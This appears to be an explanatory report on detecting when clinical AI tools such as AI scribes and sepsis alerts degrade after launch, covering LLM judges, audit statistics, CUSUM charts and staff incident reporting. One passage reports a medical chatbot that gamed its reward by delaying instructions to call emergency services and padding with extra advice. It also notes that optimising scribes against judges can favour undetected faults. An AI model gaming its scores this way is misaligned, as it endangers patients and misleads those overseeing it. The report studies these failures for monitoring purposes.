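Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. It still missed most omissions, particularly when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere. The eight original designs ran without extended reasoning to keep costs realistic. Judges based on another company's model did somewhat better but had the same weakness, as did the researchers' own commercial judge.

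The instruction matters even more than the design. In their audit of the three scribes, Fox and colleagues had judges re-review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, under different conditions.

| Judge | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, told to refute whatever it defensibly could | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
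| First model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were the same each time, so the first two rows show that a hospital's apparent error rate could double because someone switched the judge to a different model. They also show that a vendor's error rate is hard to interpret without the judge's instructions. NHS England tells hospitals to obtain that rate, but Fox and colleagues found no standard for calculating it.

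A judge can also agree with clinicians on nearly every note and still miss all the unsafe ones. If clinicians mark five of 100 notes unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with them on 95.

If a vendor tries to improve the scribe by keeping whichever prompt scores highest, it favours drafts with faults that the judge overlooks. Omissions could then become more common while the scores improve. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a medical chatbot trained on such scores. The chatbot learned to delay decisive instructions, such as to call emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice.

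### Has the scribe changed, or the judge?

Suppose the share of drafts that pass falls from 94% to 90%. The scribe may be worse, the consultations may be harder, or the judge may have become stricter after an update to its own model. To separate the last cause from the other two, a hospital can keep a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded and have the judge rescore them every month. Because the notes stay the same, the judge has changed if their scores shift by more than chance would explain.

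Judges are not perfectly consistent, so some verdicts will change by chance. In the tests on paired notes, the judges gave the same note the same verdict 93.2% of the time. At that rate, about 34 verdicts in a fixed set of 500 notes would differ between two runs, some in each direction, and the net change would have a standard deviation of about six notes. A fall of four percentage points, or 20 notes, would be strong evidence that the judge had become stricter.

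The fixed set can't show whether the judge still works on current notes. If a new version of the scribe writes in a different style, the judge may miss errors it would have caught in the old style. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of new notes. The table shows how the three measurements relate to each other.

| Judge's pass rate, new notes | Judge's pass rate, fixed notes | Errors clinicians find in new notes | Likely explanation |
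|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Rise | The scribe is worse or the consultations are harder |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | The judge is stricter |
| Steady | Steady | Rise | The scribe is worse in a way the judge can't see |
| Steady | Rises | Rise | The scribe is worse and the judge is more lenient |

To tell changes in the scribe from changes in the consultations, a hospital could also play the same recordings to the scribe at intervals, much as Fox and colleagues did with three products. They spent about $530 on model fees for 565 notes, though the recordings have to play in real time. They warn that a run of 115 notes is too small to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten points. A run of that size would be similarly weak at detecting a slow decline.

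### What clinicians' edits show

Every correction a clinician makes leaves a difference between the draft and the signed note. Vendors can measure these differences for every user without asking anyone to fill in a form.

Many edits concern clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from two vendors' drafts. Of these, 40% involved tests and procedures, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted none, which suggests they were mostly filling gaps. Edits may therefore reveal some of the omissions that judges miss.

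Edits also reflect physicians' preferences. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) studied notes written by a diagnostic system, not a scribe. Physicians often edited the notes, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. If a few heavy editors join a clinic, its edit rate will rise even if the drafts are as good as before.

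A falling edit rate is harder still to interpret. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) warns that clinicians who trust a tool or are short of time review its notes less closely. In simple terms:

share of notes corrected = share with an error × share of errors that clinicians correct

In the earlier example, the share of notes without the emergency advice doubled from 2% to 4%. Suppose that over the same year doctors went from correcting 80% of these omissions to correcting 40%. They would correct 1.6% of all notes at both the start and the end of the year, so a chart of these edits would be flat. But the share of signed notes without the advice would have risen sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.4%.

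Doctors may also stop using the parts of the draft they distrust, as *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found. The sections they still use need less editing, so the editing figures improve even though the tool has become less useful to them.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both heavily edited notes and unedited ones, which were 14.9% of the notes they could measure. A rise in unedited notes could be an early sign that doctors are reading less carefully, though better drafts would also cause a rise. Someone has to check the notes independently to tell which it is. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before looking at the draft. This can expose omissions because the clinician has not yet seen what the scribe included.

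### A proposed CUSUM on disagreement

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose having clinicians audit random notes and using a CUSUM to track how often the clinicians disagree with the judge, but report no trial of this method. The clinicians should assess each note before seeing the judge's verdict, since incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in a mammography study.

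If clinicians audited 20 notes a week and normally disagreed with the judge on 10%, the chart's scores would be the same as for surgical patients with a 10% risk of death. If the chart were set to give a false alarm about once a year, or every 1,000 notes, it would take about four weeks to detect a doubling of the odds of disagreement.

The missing emergency advice would take much longer to detect. If the judge overlooked every omission, disagreement would rise only from 10% to 12%, and the chart would take about 370 notes, or more than four months, to detect the change. A separate chart for this omission would take about 175 notes, or nine weeks. But ten such charts, each for a different kind of error, would together give about ten false alarms a year.

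Disagreement between the judge and the clinicians can also stay level while the scribe gets worse. If the scribe invents more examination findings, which judges detect fairly well, the judge and the clinicians will fail the same notes and keep agreeing. A hospital would also need to chart the share of audited notes in which clinicians find an error. New auditors can cause false signals. When three urologists reviewed an AI auditor's findings on 124 consultations, they reached only slight to fair agreement about which ones mattered.

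The audits also take time. Physicians in the Davis pilot needed a median of 38 seconds per note, but they remembered the visit, whereas an outside auditor has to read the transcript. Hospitals using the same scribe could share the work. If 20 of them each audited five notes a week, the separate chart for emergency advice would signal in under four weeks, still with one false alarm a year. That assumes the omission became more common at all 20 hospitals at once, so they would need to know which version of the scribe each was using.

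## Turning staff reports into a monitoring signal

Hospitals that share the work of checking AI notes still have to decide which tools and sites to check first. Staff reports could guide that choice, but only if somebody collects them, records which tool each one concerns and knows how many to expect when nothing is wrong. Hospitals have collected reports of medical errors for decades, and some reporting systems are starting to include questions about AI.

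### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI is a US non-profit that evaluates medical devices and investigates their failures. Since 1972 it has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology. ECRI (2026) announced on 25 August that the network would now explicitly take reports about AI.

A clinician or hospital can report a wrong output, a malfunction or unsafe behaviour to ECRI, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers triage and investigate each report, then tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI sends manufacturers, hospitals and regulators a hazard report with recommendations.

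Alongside the announcement, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Respondents encountered note-writing tools more often than any other kind of AI.

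The survey can't show how often AI makes mistakes, because it counts people instead of outputs, and leaders at large hospitals hear about more mistakes. The most useful finding may be that 35% were unsure whether they had seen an AI error. If the people responsible for safety don't know this, their hospitals' incident records are unlikely to be complete.

There are few results so far. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) covers a talk on 18 November by ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker. He said the network had begun to receive AI reports but didn't say how many. He also said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable.

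ECRI's process suits faults that an expert can recognise from a single case, and slow decay is harder to recognise that way. If five hospitals each send one complaint about false sepsis alerts, an investigator could fairly tell each hospital that every sepsis model gives false alerts. To detect a change, ECRI would need to know which version each hospital was running, how many alerts its staff saw and how many complaints are normal.

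### Pennsylvania's missing AI reports

Pennsylvania requires its hospitals to report patient safety events to a statewide database. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) describes a first search of that database for events involving AI. The search found very few reports that named AI as a cause.

Most reports in the limited sample described AI catching a problem or trying to prevent one. In some, an AI image reader found something a person had missed. In others, software predicted that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff could not reach the patient before the fall. In the few reports in which staff blamed AI, it had misread an image or a monitoring device, or a new program had produced so many notifications that staff were reportedly slow to find an urgent result.

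The authority warns that the true number could be higher. People may not know that a device contains AI, or may not realise that the AI contributed to the event. Their reports may also mention neither "AI" nor the product's name, so a search will not find them. When a clinician follows a poor recommendation, the error may go unnoticed until much later. Joyce and colleagues add that patients and families, who often detect harm early, cannot see most clinical AI.

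These losses multiply. Suppose AI contributes to 200 events a year in a state. If staff recognise AI's role in half of them, report a tenth of those and mention AI in half of their reports, a search will find five. If the number of events then rises by a fifth, the search will probably find six, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

The authority asks staff to include "AI", the software's name and the full context in every relevant report. This should help, but it relies on busy people remembering the rule and knowing which of their tools contain AI. Joyce and colleagues suggest adding an AI flag to hospitals' existing reporting forms and having an AI specialist review any report that might involve an AI tool. The specialist can check the tool against an inventory of the hospital's clinical AI, so the person reporting doesn't need to know whether it contains AI.

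### AI reports in the FDA's database

The FDA's database of device problems covers the whole country, but its reports on AI are even less suited to finding slow change. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. Two products dominated, a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose monitor.

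That does not mean these products were unsafe. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, and the makers may have been more diligent about reporting. The lack of usage data also made it impossible to compare artery-closure devices from voluntary reports.

Many reports also lack basic details, and more often for AI than for devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
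|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without a location, an analyst can't tell whether five complaints came from five hospitals or one. If a report doesn't give the date of the event, the analyst has to chart it by the date it arrived, which may be much later.

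The form's categories (death, injury or malfunction) are also a problem. Malfunctions made up 91% of the AI reports, and the only two deaths in the sample had no known connection with the device, according to their descriptions. Babic and colleagues argue that the usual idea of a malfunction doesn't fit drift, where the program runs as designed but the patients have changed, or a model that works poorly for one group of patients.

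*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses a finer classification, sorting reports into 27 kinds of device problem, one of which is for software. But the software category covers ordinary programs as well as AI, so it groups crashes with slow losses of accuracy.

### Staff involvement after launch

Clinicians often help design and test AI tools, but their role after launch is much less clear. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 published frameworks for developing or evaluating decision-support tools. Nine did not cover practitioner involvement. The other 23 recommended it at most stages, but none suggested it for post-market surveillance.

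The review covers written guidance up to September 2024, so it doesn't show what hospitals do. Twelve of the 32 frameworks are guides for researchers writing up a study, where there is little reason to discuss a product that has been in use for years. Even so, none of the 32 offers hospitals advice on using their nurses' observations to monitor a tool.

A newer review, which Yesil (2026) summarises without naming in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, seems to have found the same gap in practice. It covered 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live is too strong, because a study can leave out a routine that the hospital has, and many studies end soon after launch.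 Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, for example, read staff comments every working day, though only those about simple alert rules.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes the problem from the nurses' side. It is an advocacy report, based partly on focus groups, from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of AI companies. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real experiences, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

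The report can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a nurse who sees a wrong instruction may not know whether it came from the sepsis score, the chart summary or a colleague. Even a nurse who does know may have nobody to report it to. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that feedback from users may not reach the people with the authority to change a system.

### Why remarks stay informal

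Research on hospital safety in general helps explain why staff can know about a problem that the organisation has not recorded. In 2011, for *Beyond metrics*, Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods (2015) interviewed 107 people involved in healthcare quality and safety in England, most of them in senior positions. The public inquiry into Stafford's hospital was in the news at the time.

The leaders valued what they heard on the wards, which they called soft intelligence, but had difficulty telling a serious concern from the normal "moans and gripes". Many waited until they had heard the same thing from several people. Others checked remarks and official figures against each other. Some used stories mainly to illustrate the figures.

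Each of these habits is reasonable, but they all work badly when a change is slow and scattered across hospitals. Someone who waits for repetition may hear only one remark, because the other four were made at four other hospitals. Someone who checks the remark against the dashboard will find nothing, because the change is still too small to show there. The remark then looks like a one-off, and nobody writes it down. A lack of complaints can also lead people to dismiss figures. At Bristol and Stafford, officials who had access to death rates discounted them because they had heard no complaints.

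Martin and colleagues also caution that forcing remarks into a standard form can remove what made them useful. They favour leaders who seek out views that challenge their own picture of the hospital. That is good advice for one hospital, but a network of 20 can't compare conversations unless somebody records them in some form.

*Making soft intelligence hard* (Martin, Aveling and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with staff at all levels as well as leaders, who can explain why they discount a remark but not why a nurse keeps quiet. Some staff worried about having to turn a suspicion into hard evidence, and about starting a formal process that would assign blame. Vague concerns were the hardest to raise. "The score seems off lately" is that kind of concern, and it may be the earliest sign that a model has started to decay.

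### Inferring worry from how nurses chart

One way around this reluctance is to collect what staff know without asking them to report it. The best-tested example is CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital patients. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to record more than the routine requires, for instance by taking vital signs more often or adding comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that colleagues rarely read these comments, even though a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before the patient's measurements change. CONCERN uses machine learning to detect these patterns of extra recording and shows the whole care team the patient's estimated risk.

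The trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, set out a one-year study at two sites. It randomised groups of patients instead of individuals because a team can't easily ignore what it sees for one patient when caring for another. The main aim was to reduce deaths, time in hospital, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions.

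The results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, cover 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units, half of which used CONCERN. Patients on the CONCERN units had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time, and their stays were about a tenth shorter. Their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher. Teams may have moved patients sooner, which could be part of the benefit, but the trial can't prove this.

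Although CONCERN detects deterioration in patients rather than in models, it is still good evidence that nurses' routine records contain information that nobody had been using, and that a hospital can collect it without extra forms.

A hospital could apply the same idea to an AI tool by counting the patients whom nurses are watching closely but whom the tool rates as low-risk. A rise in that count might mean that the tool has started to miss patients. This would help detect missing alerts, which staff seldom report. The idea is untested, and the count would also rise if more patients had problems that the tool was never meant to detect. It would fall if a ward became too short of staff to take extra measurements, so a low count could coincide with poor care.

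### A proposed design

Several of the systems above have a useful part, but none turns staff reports into a statistical signal about an AI tool. The design proposed below combines those parts but has not been trialled.

1. Staff report a doubtful output with one tap. The software adds the tool, its version, the site, the time and the output itself. Staff can choose a reason or type a few words, but don't have to.
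2. The hospital counts how many outputs staff saw, which gives the number of reports to expect.
3. A chart compares the reports received with the number expected, for each tool and site and for groups of sites that share a version.
4. If the chart signals, a clinician audits a random sample of recent outputs from the tools and sites concerned.
5. The person who reported gets an answer, even if the answer is that the tool was right.

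PACS-AI, an open platform for running AI on medical images, already does much of the first step. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) explains that clinicians can rate any output as they review it and, if they disagree, fill in a short questionnaire about why. The platform logs the inputs, outputs, time and model version either way. The questionnaire's list of reasons is fixed, which makes reports easy to count but leaves no place for unexpected faults, so a free-text box is worth adding. Text clustering could then help find unfamiliar complaints.

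If an output never appears, staff can't report the problem with a button attached to it, so they also need a button in the patient's record to report an alert they expected but didn't get. The software could add to the report a list of every AI tool that had processed that patient's data, so a nurse wouldn't have to know which one had failed.

An incident that didn't involve AI shows why the audit should follow quickly. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority describes a nurse who found at about 10 p.m. one Sunday that her pager was not receiving heart alarms. She sent a test page to every other nurse's pager on the unit and found that none of them worked. The failure affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. Engineers had restored the alarms by 12:30 a.m. If the hospital had waited for several units to complain before investigating, it might have waited a long time.

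### Twelve reports in three months

Few AI faults allow such a simple test, so the hospital has to judge how strongly a handful of reports suggests a fault. Suppose staff at one hospital see 500 sepsis alerts a month, of which about 100 are correct, and normally report one in 250, or two a month. An update then starts attaching some alerts to the wrong patient, so 40 alerts a month that would have been correct are now wrong. Staff find these errors more striking than ordinary false alerts and report one in 20, which adds two reports a month. The fault therefore raises the expected number of reports from two a month to four.

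Over the next three months it receives four, five and three. The formula for yearly death totals gives each month's score, with reports in place of deaths. The running total of the scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reports are if something is wrong than if nothing is. Over the three months there were 12 reports against six expected:

likelihood ratio = e^(12 ln 2 − 6) ≈ 10

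To turn this into a probability, the hospital needs a starting estimate of how often its tools develop this kind of fault. Suppose about 1% do in any quarter. The odds are then 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives about 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%.

| Month | Reports | Running total | Likelihood ratio | Probability that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2% |
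| 2 | 5 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 9% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 9% |

The third month hardly changes the result, because three reports are about as likely under either explanation.

A 9% probability of a fault justifies auditing the tool but not pausing it. If the burden of an audit is a fiftieth of the harm the fault would do, the audit is worth doing whenever the probability is above 2%. Pausing the tool is more serious because patients also lose its correct alerts. If pausing a working tool does half as much harm as leaving a faulty one running, pausing is justified only when the probability is above one in three.

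The starting estimate matters as much as the reports. If the vendor had just released a major update, the hospital might start from 5% instead of 1%, and the same 12 reports would raise the probability to 35%, which would justify a pause. This is another reason to record the version with every report.

More charts also mean more false alarms. If nothing is wrong, a site has about a 2% chance of receiving 12 or more reports in three months, so a network with 100 charts would do about two unnecessary audits a quarter, which seems manageable. A real fault of this size would have slightly more than a 50% chance of producing 12 or more reports in the same period.

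By the rule of thumb for CUSUM charts, a single hospital would take about five months to detect even a doubling if its chart allowed one false alarm every five years. If the same update had affected five hospitals and the chart combined their reports, the delay would be just over a month, provided somebody knew which five had the update.

This design is much worse at detecting gradual decay that produces no new kind of error. If the share of correct alerts slips from 20% to 16%, false alerts rise only from 400 to 420 a month. If staff go on reporting one false alert in 200, reports will rise from 2 to 2.1 a month, which no chart could distinguish from chance. Staff reports are best at revealing errors that look different from the usual ones. To detect a slow loss of accuracy, the hospital still has to compare predictions with labels.

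Some reports should bypass the chart. If a nurse reports that an AI tool nearly caused a death, the hospital should respond without waiting for the monthly count. Schabacker asked who has the authority to intervene, and Health Data Management divides that authority into overriding the tool at once, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into use. A hospital should assign all three powers before launch so that someone can act when a signal appears.

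### Adding reports to a performance chart

Suppose the hospital now audits 100 alerts chosen at random from the fourth month and finds that 12 were correct. The share should be 20% if nothing is wrong and 12% if the update is at fault. The likelihood ratio is:

(0.12/0.20)^12 × (0.88/0.80)^88 ≈ 9.6

Multiplying this by the 10 from the reports gives about 97, which raises the original 1% suspicion to nearly 50% and gives the hospital good reason to pause the tool. Without the staff reports, the same audit would have raised the suspicion only to about 9%. Because multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, a hospital can add the report score (2.3) to the performance chart score (also 2.3 here) and track the total.

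This is valid only if the two kinds of evidence are independent once one knows whether the tool is faulty:

P(reports, audit | faulty) = P(reports | faulty) × P(audit | faulty)

The same has to hold if the tool is sound. In practice, at least three things can break the rule.

A chance run of false alerts can count twice, once in the staff reports and again in the audit. The same can happen when complaints are used to choose which sites to chart. The audit in the example avoids this by using alerts from the month after the reports. Removing the reported alerts from the audit instead would leave out the errors that staff had noticed and make the tool look better than it is.

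An outside cause can also affect both false alerts and complaints. An influx of very sick patients could increase both for months, even if nobody had changed the model. The hospital can reduce this problem by comparing its results with those of similar hospitals that use a different version of the model.

Staff who know that the performance chart has signalled may start to report errors they would previously have ignored, and auditors who know which tool staff have complained about may judge its alerts more harshly. Auditors should therefore review a mixture of alerts from affected and unaffected sites without knowing which are which.

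The two scores must also test for the same fault. Staff may press the button because an alert is slow to close or appears at a bad moment, and neither complaint is evidence that the model has become less accurate. A total used to track accuracy should therefore count only reports that describe a wrong output. When a hospital is unsure whether the conditions hold, it is safer to use the reports to choose where to audit and to judge the tool on the audit alone.

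### What distorts the count

A count of reports depends on how many errors occur and on how willing people are to report them:

reports = errors that staff notice × share that they report

The chart doesn't show which of the two has changed. Publicity raises the second. A safety bulletin, a news story or an appeal like ECRI's could lead staff everywhere to send more reports about tools that are working normally. If reports about all the hospital's AI tools rose by half in the same quarter, the expected number for the sepsis alert would be nine instead of six, and the likelihood ratio for 12 reports would fall from 10 to about 0.5. The reports would then be weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The hospital should base this correction on reports about other vendors' tools. If it used reports about the same tool at other sites, a faulty update that reached every site at once would look like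 publicity.

Duplicate reports have a similar effect. Five nurses on one shift may report the same strange alert, or one person may enter it several times. If five of the 12 reports described the same event, there would be only eight separate events, and the likelihood ratio would be 0.6, assuming that the normal rate of two a month also counted separate events. Five people who agree about an event are more convincing than one, but their reports don't show that the error is happening more often. The software can group reports about the same patient and output, and the chart can limit how much one person adds to the total. In San Francisco, one physician wrote about a third of the comments on the AI note-writing tool.

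Fatigue has the opposite effect. People who hear nothing back may stop reporting, and those who see the same fault every day may come to accept it. If the number of errors doubles while staff become half as willing to report them, the chart will stay flat. The design includes a reply to each reporter because that may slow the decline. A hospital can also measure the problem by asking staff for a verdict on a random sample of outputs. If 20 hospitals each show 500 alerts a month and ask about one in 50, they will collect up to 200 verdicts a month that don't depend on who chooses to report. Asking much more often would add to the interruptions that staff already dislike.

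Fear of blame is harder to correct because it varies from ward to ward. A nurse who followed a wrong recommendation may have to admit their own mistake to report the tool's. At Stafford, colleagues threatened the nurse who reported that staff were falsifying waiting times. A confidential channel outside the hospital, such as ECRI's, offers some protection, but on a small ward the details of a case can still identify the person who reported it. The wards where people are most afraid may therefore send the fewest reports, and a hospital that audits only where staff complain could miss them. Some audits should go to sites chosen at random, including those that have reported nothing.
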